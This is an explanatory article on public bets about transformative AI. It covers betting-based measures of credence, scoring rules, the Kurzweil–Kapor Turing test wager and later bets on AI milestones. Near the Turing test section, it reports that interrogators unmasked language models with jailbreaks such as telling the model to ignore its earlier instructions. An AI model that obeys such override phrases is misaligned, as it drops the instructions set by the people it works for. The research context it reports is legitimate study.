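# Betting on transformative AI: how the wagers are built and what they show about people's probabilities

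## What accepting a bet says about a person's probability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions differ, so two writers who predict AGI for the same year may have different machines in mind. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Transformative AI is any AI, whatever its abilities, that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

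Researchers, economists and entrepreneurs disagree about whether and when transformative AI will exist, and whether humanity would survive it. Some have bet money on their opinions. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A bet from August 2026 is about explosive economic growth.

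People can bet on a claim without being certain of it, and the odds they accept help put a number on their credence, or degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecaster who calls AGI by 2035 "quite possible" might mean 5% or 60%. If she stakes $100 to win $300 on it, an observer can infer that her credence is above 25%, provided that she is betting to make money and that a dollar will be worth as much to her whether or not AGI arrives. Both assumptions are questionable when the bet is about AI.

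### Kant, Ramsey and de Finetti on betting

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, A824/B852), Immanuel Kant called betting the usual test of whether someone firmly believes a claim or is merely persuaded of it. By persuasion he meant a judgment that rests on something peculiar to the person but seems objective to them. A man may state his view as if he could not be wrong, and then an offer to bet disconcerts him. He will bet one ducat but not ten, because at ten he first realizes that he could be mistaken. If he imagines staking the happiness of his whole life, he finds that his belief is not nearly strong enough for that. Kant concluded that a practical belief of this kind always has a degree. A post on Econlib, an economics site, quotes the passage as a reason to think better of Kant.

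Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, states the test as a conditional: if a person firmly holds a claim to be true, they will bet on it. Refusing therefore shows that the firm belief was missing, but accepting does not prove that it was there. This limit on what acceptance proves is sound and applies to every wager on AI. The inference from refusal needs more support than Kant gave it, because people also turn down bets for reasons unrelated to the claim. They may dislike gambling, find the wording vague, or doubt that the other side will pay.

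In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey described the old way of measuring a belief, which is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person will accept. He thought the method fundamentally sound, but inexact and not general enough. An extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so equal sums of money don't have equal value to everyone. A person may also be especially eager or reluctant to bet, and the offer itself may change the opinion it is supposed to measure.

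Ramsey's remedy was to replace money with value as the person sees it. He began with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth by itself makes no difference to how good the person finds the world. "The coin will land heads" is usually one. If someone prefers one prize to another but does not care which comes with heads and which with tails, her credence in heads is one half. Ramsey used such choices to build a scale of value, which let him measure belief in other propositions. If she is indifferent between a certain outcome worth v and a gamble that yields an outcome worth w if a proposition is true and u if it is false, her credence in the proposition is (v − u)/(w − u).

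In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott treats Ramsey's essay as a proposal for measuring credences empirically, and gives a new theorem that doesn't need Ramsey's ethically neutral starting point. People who bet on AI use a simpler method, betting dollars on events that hardly anyone is neutral about.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently arrived at a similar account. His central requirement was coherence, meaning that an opponent cannot combine bets at a person's prices into a sure loss for her. Suppose she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AGI arrives by 2040, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. She would then spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever happens. To avoid such losses, her prices must obey the laws of probability. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, give the resulting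 definition of a person's credence as the price of a fair bet divided by the prize, where a bet is fair if she is willing to take either side of it.

De Finetti did not think that people have such exact prices in their heads. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) quotes an early essay in which he replaces his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious agent who has no trouble grading his beliefs. In 1962 he and the American statistician Leonard Savage conceded that nobody would really accept all the bets the theory requires. On this reading, the betting scheme defines credence for an idealised person who has thought the matter through. Real people who bet on AI usually accept one bet, on one side, at one price.

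### The break-even rule

Let one party stake *a* dollars to win *b* dollars if some event happens. A stake is what a party loses if the bet goes against it, so the other party stakes *b* to win *a*. If the first party has credence *p* in the event, her expected gain is

p·b − (1 − p)·a

and this is greater than zero only if

p > a/(a + b).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability, at which her expected gain is zero. The other party's expected gain is (1 − p)·a − p·b, where *p* is now his own probability for the event. It is positive only if that probability is below the same fraction.

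An accepted bet therefore gives only a lower bound on the credence of the party betting on the event and an upper bound on the credence of the party betting against it. If the party betting on the event stakes $100 against $300, the break-even probability is 25%. The two parties' credences could be 26% and 24%, or 95% and 1%, so the bet doesn't show how much they disagree. In a 4:1 bet, such as the one on economic growth, the break-even probability is 20% if the party betting on the event stakes the smaller sum and 80% if that party stakes the larger.

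A person can sensibly bet on an event that she thinks is unlikely. Suppose she thinks AGI by 2030 has a probability of 15%, and someone offers her $900 against her $100. The break-even probability is 10%. By her own estimate, she has an 85% chance of losing her $100, but her average gain is 0.15 × $900 − 0.85 × $100 = $50. If a newspaper reported that she had bet on AGI by 2030, the report would be true, but most readers would wrongly conclude that she expects AGI by then. Likewise, someone who thinks AGI by 2030 is 70% likely should be glad to bet against it if he can stake $100 to win $900.

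An observer could narrow the bounds by looking at the bets that de Finetti's idealised agent refuses, since that agent takes every favourable bet. Vicig and Seidenfeld compare de Finetti's account with a looser one that the statistician Cedric Smith proposed in 1961. Smith allowed a person two numbers, a lower and an upper probability. If they are 53% and 73%, she will bet on the event at any price below 53 cents on the dollar and against it at any price above 73 cents, and between the two she may stay out. On Smith's account, refusing to bet at 60 cents is no evidence that her probability is below 60%, since she may have no settled view at that level of detail. De Finetti and Savage replied that such an interval reflects incomplete knowledge of an opinion, not a new sort of opinion. They compared it to the area of a triangle when only two sides have been measured, which is definite even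 though the measurer cannot yet say what it is. The dispute makes little difference to reading a public wager, because on either view an acceptance supports a one-sided bound and a refusal is hard to interpret.

The eagerness to bet that Ramsey described changes the bound. If making the bet is worth an extra *v* dollars to a person whether she wins or loses, because she enjoys it or it brings her attention, her expected gain rises by *v* and the threshold falls to (a − v)/(a + b). For someone who stakes $100 to win $300 and would have paid $20 for the publicity alone, the threshold falls from 25% to 20%. If betting is a nuisance that she would pay $20 to avoid, it rises to 30%.

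This could also explain why Kant's man bets one ducat but not ten. The *Critique of Pure Reason* gives the size of the stake but not the odds, and at fixed odds the break-even probability is the same for both stakes. But suppose the man's credence is 40%, the bets are at even odds, and the pleasure of standing by his word is worth half a ducat to him. He then bets one ducat, because his threshold is 25%, but declines to bet ten, because the threshold rises to 47.5%. He need not have changed his mind, although Kant thought the larger sum made him notice his own fallibility, and that may well happen too. Small stakes between well-known people are therefore weak evidence about their credences, whichever way they bet.

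### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome than in the other

So far a dollar has counted the same whether or not the event happens. For a football match this is close enough. For transformative AI it is doubtful, because the event could make people so rich that another dollar hardly matters, or take away a bettor's salary and make each remaining dollar precious. Economists call the worth of one more dollar its marginal utility. Write m_E for the value of money to a bettor if the event happens and m_N for its value if it does not. The person who stakes *a* to win *b* on the event now gains on average only if p·b·m_E exceeds (1 − p)·a·m_N, and the threshold becomes

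p > a·m_N/(a·m_N + b·m_E).

If the two values are equal they cancel, and the simple rule returns.

In the same bet as before, Ada stakes $100 against Ben's $300 and wins if transformative AI arrives by the deadline. She is a translator who expects to lose her job to AI, so a dollar would be worth three times as much to her in that outcome (m_E = 3, m_N = 1). Her threshold is 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. Ben owns shares in AI companies and expects to be rich if the event happens, so a dollar would then be worth only a third as much to him. His threshold is 100/(100 + 100), or 50%, and because he is betting against the event, he accepts at any credence below that. If Ada's credence is 15% and Ben's is 45%, both should take the bet, which serves each of them as a kind of insurance by paying out when a dollar is worth more to them. To an observer, Ada will seem to believe in transformative AI and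 Ben to doubt it, even though Ben thinks it three times as likely as she does.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane set out the general problem in *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (1990). De Finetti's test still works as a test of coherence. If a person's money is worth more in some outcomes than in others, she can post prices that obey every law of probability, and nobody can force a sure loss on her. But those prices need not be her credences. If she is indifferent at *a* against *b*, an observer learns only that, by the formula, p·m_E divided by (1 − p)·m_N equals a/b. Infinitely many combinations of credence and value of money satisfy that equation, and further bets on the same event only confirm the ratio. To work out her credence, the observer needs other information, such as her own account of what money would be worth to her.

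How much this matters depends on the event. A program passing some test within three years probably wouldn't change the value of a dollar much, so the simple rule works well enough for a bet on that. An economic explosion would change it. If the event kills everyone, m_E is zero for both parties, and the threshold for betting on it is 100% at any odds. People who expect extinction have therefore turned to prepaid bets, in which the doubter pays at the start.

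### Scoring rules as an alternative to haggling

Two people who negotiate a bet have reasons to conceal what they think. The believer gets better odds by sounding less sure than she is, and the doubter by sounding less doubtful. They settle on a price that both accept, which gives only a bound on each person's credence. De Finetti and Savage showed how to get an exact number in an example published in 1962, which Vicig and Seidenfeld retell with prices in euros.

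Suppose a person can buy any of 200 tickets. A hundred of them pay €100 each if an event happens, and they are priced at €1, €2, €3 and so on up to €100. The other hundred have the same prices and pay €100 each if the event does not happen. If she thinks the event is 63% likely, she maximises her expected gain by buying the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it, for a total of €2,719. If the event happens, she collects €6,300 and is €3,581 ahead. If it does not, she collects €3,700 and is €981 ahead. Each ticket is a small bet with its own break-even probability, so the price of the last ticket she buys on the event shows her probability to within a percentage point.

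De Finetti and Savage used the example against Smith. They assumed that a person with Smith's interval of 53% to 73% would buy only 53 tickets on the event and 27 against it. Whatever the outcome, she would end up €90 poorer than if she had bought ten more tickets on each side, which together cost €910 and are certain to return €1,000. The arithmetic is right, but Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the assumption because it has her judge every ticket in isolation, when anyone who considered the extra tickets together would see the certain €90 gain.

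A person who buys the first *n* tickets on the event and the first 100 − *n* against it gains 4,950 − (100 − *n*)² euros if the event happens and 4,950 − *n*² euros if it does not. Her gain is a constant minus the square of her error. This is a proper scoring rule, a formula that rewards forecasts so that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her true credence. Two such rules are in common use. Let *r* be the reported probability, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

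- Quadratic rule: the penalty is (x − r)². Forecasters call it the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier.
- Logarithmic rule: the score is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

Under both the quadratic and logarithmic rules, a person gets the best expected score by reporting their actual credence. If the credence is *p* and the reported probability is *r*, the expected quadratic penalty is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². Its derivative with respect to *r* is 2(r − p), which is zero only at r = p. The expected logarithmic score has derivative p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is also zero only at r = p.

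Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. The table shows her expected score for each of four probabilities she could report. For comparison, it also includes a rule whose penalty equals the size of the error.

| Report | Expected quadratic penalty | Expected logarithmic score | Expected size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | minus infinity | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.183 | −0.640 | 0.23 |
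| 20% | 0.160 | −0.500 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.50 |

Under both proper rules, she does best by honestly reporting 20%. The rule in the last column would lead her to report zero, although it looks just as reasonable. The two proper rules differ most for confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If the event happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% receive almost the same quadratic penalty, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave it zero receives a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. The logarithmic rule therefore distinguishes better between forecasters on questions about rare catastrophes, where the dispute is often between 1% and 0.1%.

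A scoring rule needs no opponent or agreed odds, but someone must provide the reward. If the reward is money, the possibility that the event changes the value of money affects scoring rules as much as bets. A forecaster who maximises expected value will report p·m_E/(p·m_E + (1 − p)·m_N) under either rule. If her credence is 30% and a dollar would be worth a third as much to her after the event, her best report is 12.5%.

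### "By that date" and "ever"

Every bet needs a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides who has won, and for bets on AI the rule nearly always contains a deadline. Without one, the doubter could never collect. Suppose two people bet on whether superintelligence will ever exist. If it arrives, that proves it is possible and the believer wins. If it has not arrived by 2100, the believer can say that it may still come, and can give the same answer at any later date, because its absence by a given date does not prove that it is impossible.

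Kant wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that he would bet everything he had that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited, if some experience could settle the question. Merle objects that this would not be a real bet, because a bettor has partial knowledge of the matter and Kant had no access to those worlds at all. Either way, Kant could not lose anything by making the offer until somebody could check.

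A deadline makes the bet workable, but it also changes the proposition. The probability that AGI arrives by 2035 is the probability that it ever arrives multiplied by the probability that, if it ever does, it does so by 2035. Suppose Clara is 90% sure that AGI will arrive some day, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that it will come by 2035 if it comes at all. Her credence in AGI by 2035 is 9%. David thinks there is only a 30% chance that AGI will ever arrive, but he expects present methods either to succeed quickly or to run out, so he gives a two-thirds chance that it will come by 2035 if it comes at all. His credence in AGI by 2035 is 20%. If the bet is $100 on AGI by 2035 against $600, the break-even probability is 14.3%, so David should bet on AGI by 2035 and Clara should bet against it. Anyone who read their bet as a disagreement about whether AGI will ever arrive would wrongly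 conclude that David thinks it more likely than Clara does.

De Finetti used the same multiplication in 1931 to show the effect of vague probabilities. As Vicig and Seidenfeld report the example, a doctor has an 80% to 95% chance of visiting a patient and, if he comes, a 25% to 40% chance of curing him. The chance that he visits and cures the patient is therefore between 20% and 38%. Someone with only a rough idea of whether AGI is achievable, and how soon, will likewise have a wide range for any given date, and a single bet at a single price will not narrow it much.

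David's bet sets a lower bound on his credence that AGI will exist by 2035. The same bound applies to his credence that AGI will ever exist, because an event cannot be more likely to happen by 2035 than to happen at all. Clara's bet sets an upper bound on her credence that AGI will exist by 2035, but it does not limit her credence that AGI will exist by some later date.

If 2035 passes without AGI, Clara wins the bet, but the result should change David's view much more than hers. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, his credence that AGI will ever come falls from 30% to 12.5%, because he had put most of that probability before the deadline. Clara's falls only from 90% to 89%, because she already thought AGI was unlikely by then. She can collect her $100 from David and still expect AGI within her lifetime.

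## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on the Turing test

In 2002 the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, opened Long Bets, a website for public wagers on events years or decades away. Wired announced the site that May and explained that sceptics could now answer a grand claim with "Would you bet on that?", which is roughly the test Kant proposed for how firmly someone believes a claim.

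Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), the site's first entry, is Kapor's prediction that no computer will have passed the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil took the other side. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 in stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, the money will go to the Kurzweil Foundation. Both sides of a Long Bet put in equal amounts, so each man staked about $10,000.

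### What the two men argued

In his essay *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that a machine could not talk like a person without human experience. People learn mainly from experience, he wrote, and most of what they know about bodies, perceptions and feelings is tacit, so nobody has written it down. A computer that learned by reading scanned books, as Kurzweil proposed, would lack this knowledge, and a clever judge would notice. Kapor could imagine a machine winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because the show tests recall of facts. He also pointed to the "expert systems" of the 1980s, programs that were supposed to match human specialists but worked only on narrow, rigid subjects.

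Kurzweil relied on trends. He put the brain's capacity at about 20 million billion operations a second, which he called a conservatively high estimate, and expected ordinary silicon chips to reach it before 2020. The software would come from studying the brain. Scientists had already reverse-engineered two dozen of its several hundred regions, and within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells could map the rest from inside the brain. Once a machine understood basic language, it could read everything people had written. He agreed with Kapor that emotion was the hardest part, but thought engineers could copy it like any other ability of the brain.

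The two men agreed that the test was hard to cheat. Kurzweil wrote that no set of tricks would get a machine through a properly designed test without intelligence "at a fully human level". Kapor thought a machine would need human experiences to fool a smart judge. They could therefore use the test as a stand-in for whether machines can match the human mind.

### How the test works

Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, left out most of what a bet needs. He did mention five minutes of questioning and a 70% rate of correct identification, but, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, these figures belong to his prediction about machines around the year 2000 and are not the criterion for passing. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled in the details after consulting Kapor:

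1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or name someone, and these two members choose the third. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints a person with a middle position.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human competitors, or "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Nobody whose intelligence has had help from machines or genetic engineering may take part.
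3. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message, for two hours each. This makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. All four candidates try to seem human and may invent a past.
4. Each judge declares each candidate human or machine. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
5. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median rank of two of the foils.

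The computer has to pass on both the verdicts and the ranking. Suppose two judges mistake the same awkward foil for the machine and rank the computer just above him. The computer has fooled both judges but fails the ranking because the other two foils are still ahead of it.

Luck matters a good deal under these rules. If the computer imitated humans perfectly, the judges could only rank the four candidates at random. Assuming each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, counting the possible rankings gives the computer a 36 in 64 chance, or about 56%, of passing a trial. A full session has at least three such trials, and Kurzweil's rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. In a session of three trials, a perfect imitator would succeed 92% of the time if one pass were enough, but only 18% of the time if it had to pass all three. The committee will have to settle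 the required number before anyone can know how hard the test is.

Kurzweil, any other committee member or the foundation can call a session before 2029, but a person who calls one must find the money for it. The foundation need not hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029.

### What the stakes reveal

Long Bets allows only even odds, which put the break-even probability at 50%. Taken at face value, the bet shows that in 2002 Kurzweil put the probability of a pass by the deadline above 50% and Kapor put it below. Both sounded much surer in their essays, but neither could show that confidence by offering longer odds. Kurzweil expected engineers to be able to recreate the brain's powers "well within thirty years", and Kapor found a successful impersonation extremely difficult even to imagine.

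Each man paid his $10,000 at the start, as a tax-deductible donation to the Long Now Foundation. This removes most of the counterparty risk (the chance that the loser cannot or will not pay), which would otherwise be serious over 27 years. The winnings go to charity because of American laws against wagering, according to *The Million Dollar Long Bet* (2008). Neither man can therefore win anything for himself, and the result decides only where the money goes.

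How much it matters to Kurzweil where the money goes depends on how he values Kapor's charity. Suppose he considered a dollar for the Electronic Frontier Foundation worth 25 cents for his own foundation, and Kapor would not otherwise have given his $10,000 away. If we ignore investment growth, Kurzweil should prefer the bet to a direct gift of $10,000 to his foundation whenever his credence in winning is above one third, since even a loss brings $20,000 to a cause he partly supports. If he valued a dollar for Kapor's charity at half a dollar for his own, he should take the bet at any credence above zero.

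The fees have the opposite effect. The Long Now Foundation keeps half of the growth on the stakes. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) compares a bet with investing the same money in a charitable account, assuming that both earn 7% a year and that the rival charity is worth nothing to the bettor. To break even, the bettor needs to be 75% sure of winning over 16 years and 90% sure over 32. The same formula gives 86% for the 27 years of this bet, which would put Kurzweil's credence that a machine will pass above 86% and Kapor's below 14%. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* assumes that the stakes grow at only 3% a year while money elsewhere earns 7%. On those figures, even a bettor who is certain to win should not bet more than about 18 years ahead.

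Neither man is likely to have done such calculations. They had a public argument to advance, and the publicity probably mattered more to them than the difference between two donations. The bet is therefore poor evidence of how sure each man was, though it indicates which side he was on.

### Turing tests on language models

Researchers have run Turing tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each participant talked to one partner for five minutes and then said whether the partner was human. Participants took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. They recognised real people as human 67% of the time. If the bet's judges did no better, a real person would convince at least two of the three judges only about 75%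 of the time.

Direct comparison with a person makes the test harder for the machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time and had to pick the human, so chance is 50%. The participants were 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. When instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human 73% of the time, more often than the real people were. With only a short instruction to convince the interrogator, its rate fell to 36%. Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

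The experiment closest in length to the test in the bet took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. But judges asked only about five questions each on average and answered another judge's questions in between. In the final assessments, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few judges, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine.

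| Test | Length | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor rules | 2 hours with each of four candidates | 3, chosen by the committee | None recorded |
| Jones and Bergen, short games | Up to 5 minutes with two partners at once | Students and Prolific participants | GPT-4.5 73%, LLaMa-3.1 56%, ELIZA 23% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | 15 minutes with two partners at once | Prolific participants | GPT-5 59%, LLaMa-3.1 56%, ELIZA 17% |
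| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | 36 volunteers from a university's participant pool | GPT-5.2 at chance level |

None of these results settles the bet, because only a test run by the committee counts. The committee's test would also be much harder to pass. At the pace of the 15-minute games, a judge and a candidate would exchange about 176 messages in two hours, compared with 22 messages in 15 minutes, and longer conversations may help judges. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa-3.1 passed for human in 65% of the short games and 56% of the 15-minute ones, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

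Kapor or his representative will also have a say in choosing the judges, and can press for people who know how language models fail. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did best when they typed something strange or used "jailbreaks", such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Few of the lay participants tried this, but an expert with two hours could try dozens of variations. Jones and Bergen recommend tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology.

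### Where the bet stands

Long Bets has recorded no winner. When a chatbot named Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil found it lacking and posted a transcript to show why. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

Outside opinion has moved towards Kurzweil. *Banking on the future* (2004) noted that 53% of voters on the Long Bets site disagreed with Kapor. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% in late October 2025, with 525 forecasters. A separate Metaculus question on a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test had a median date of May 2029, which leaves Kurzweil little room for delay. These figures predate the experiments with GPT-5.2 and may have changed since.

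### What a pass would now show

If Kurzweil wins, Kapor will have been wrong about what a machine can learn from text. The experiments already count somewhat against him. Jones and Bergen found questions about human experiences among the least effective ways to expose a model, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Kapor can still cite an earlier test among rock climbers, described by Segersven and Henttonen, in which the model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

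A win would give less support to Kurzweil's own theory. He expected engineers to copy the brain, but the models that now pass short tests were trained on text. He also expected a pass to prove human-level intelligence, which recent evidence makes harder to defend. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen said the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge. Interrogators were most often right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, so a model with more knowledge than any person must avoid showing it to pass.

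Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, which may not be the same as how intelligent it is. They also argue that superficial tricks cannot explain the whole result, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. A machine would need more than slang and typing errors to get through the bet's two-hour interviews, so a pass under its rules would still be impressive. But Kapor could win even if machines outperform people at most intellectual work, because their makers might train them to admit what they are, or an expert judge might catch the machine that competes.

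In 2002 neither man had much reason to separate intelligence from the ability to pass for human. The rules do not specify the number of trials but are otherwise still precise enough to produce a winner, though the winner may not be the one who was right about machine intelligence. Some later bettors have used several milestones, partly to avoid depending on one measure. Kurzweil and Kapor can change their rules if the rules no longer fit Turing's intention of detecting human-level intelligence. However, both men must agree to any change, and as 2029 approaches, it will be easier for each to see whom a change would help.

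## Bets on lists of AI achievements: Barnett and Besiroglu, Marcus and Brundage

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, put the chance above 30% that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both forecast AI progress, thought this far too high. They replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in which they put up as much as $1,000. While Kurzweil and Kapor had relied on a single test, they listed seven events and bet that no more than one would happen.

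They offered two versions of the bet. One ran to 1 January 2026 at even odds. The other ran to 1 January 2030 and required the believer to stake three dollars for every dollar of theirs. The table lists the seven events, the main conditions, and what Barnett later thought of each prediction.

| Event | Conditions | Barnett in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| A model scores over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | A public document gives the scores | Guessing alone earns 25%, so 80% is not very impressive |
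| A laboratory trains a model with over 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices | One model only; self-driving systems don't count | Training runs were growing fast enough to get there |
| A model scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | No calculator or code | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| A model solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | First answer only; the program passes every test case | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
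| An AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | The questions were not in its training data | Gold may be easier than he had heard |
| A robot washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the cabinet | Error rate below 1%; under 120% of the human time | Probably still a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Tesla publishes the error rate | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

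Two readers accepted: Tomás B. took the 2026 version at $500 a side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, staking $1,500 against $500. By the break-even rule, to expect a profit, Tomás B. needed a credence above 50% that at least two events would happen by 2026, and Helm-Burger needed one above 75% for 2030. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he needed only a better than 25% chance of winning to come out ahead on average.

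A few months later Google's language model Minerva solved more than half of the MATH problems. Barnett downloaded the problems, found many of them simple, and lowered his estimate of his chances of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Those are the break-even probabilities, so the expected value of both bets was now about zero for him.

### How Barnett and Besiroglu lost

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he did not think he had lost yet. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both men paid.

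The wording had already caused arguments. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, and a reader declared that item met, but the rule required 80% on each of 57 tasks. Another reader declared the $1 billion item met when the British government announced a £900 million supercomputer. Barnett answered that the item referred to the cost of a single training run, not the cost of the machine. He said he would rather pay early than face years of such claims. On the play-money betting site Manifold, under the question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that only something odd could keep him from losing, such as researchers no longer publishing results on these benchmarks.

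Because of the concessions, nobody had to rule on the MMLU, APPS and training-cost items. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points on the Olympiad in 2025, which is gold-medal standard. Models had also passed 90% on MATH by then, although readers disagreed about whether some had seen the test questions in training, which the rules forbade. If both results count, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the 2026 version even without conceding.

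They did better on the physical tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, which fits the one prediction Barnett continued to defend. It also describes self-driving vehicles in mass deployment with promising early safety records, but the self-driving item named Tesla, so another company's record could not satisfy it.

### How a rule of "at least *k* of *n*" behaves

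Under such a rule, the believer wins when the *k*th event happens, even if the harder items on the list never do. Barnett and Besiroglu would lose as soon as two of their seven events had happened, so the robot and Tesla items did not protect them. Adding an item could only help the other side, because it created another way to reach two.

The chance of reaching *k* also depends on how the items are connected. Suppose each of the seven events has a 30% chance of happening by the deadline. If they are independent, the chance of at least two is

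1 − 0.7⁷ − 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶ = 67%.

At even odds, the believer should take the bet if the events are independent. They are not, because better chips, larger budgets and new training methods make most of them more likely at once. Suppose instead that there is a 25% chance of fast progress, in which each event has a 90% chance, and a 75% chance of slow progress, in which each has a 10% chance. Each event still has a 30% chance overall, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. At least two events are almost certain to happen with fast progress, but there is only a 15% chance of this with slow progress. The overall chance of at least two is therefore about 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15, or 36%, so the believer should refuse the bet.

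A demanding rule moves the other way. The table uses the same assumptions for both rules.

| Rule | Independent items | Fast or slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 7 | 67% | 36% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 0.2% | 23% |

The average number of successes is the same in both columns. The common cause makes very low and very high totals more likely, which lowers the chance of winning for a believer who needs only two successes and raises it for one who needs eight. Someone who assigned a sensible probability to every item and then multiplied them as if they were independent could misjudge the chance of winning the second bet by a factor of more than a hundred.

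### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, agreed a bet of the demanding kind with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
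2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions about it.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert.
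7. Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The break-even probability of eight successes is therefore 20,000/22,000, or 91%, and Brundage needs to believe the probability is higher than that. Marcus could accept the bet even if he thought eight successes were 85% likely, and the two men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. On Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance. Anyone who agreed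 with them would expect to lose about $16,000 by taking Brundage's side.

Both men have also pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities that receive the full $22,000. If Brundage would have given away $20,000 anyway and thinks a dollar is half as valuable to Marcus's charity as to his own, his threshold falls to 82%.

Brundage needs at least one prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery, because the other tasks on the list would give him only seven successes. If he is certain of those seven and the remaining three are independent, a 55% chance for each gives him a 91% chance of winning. If the three will all succeed or all fail together, he needs a 91% chance for each. One reader remarked that few people could do any of the three, so they go beyond what he would expect of AGI. Marcus could therefore win the bet after AGI has arrived by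 many people's definitions, much as Kapor could.

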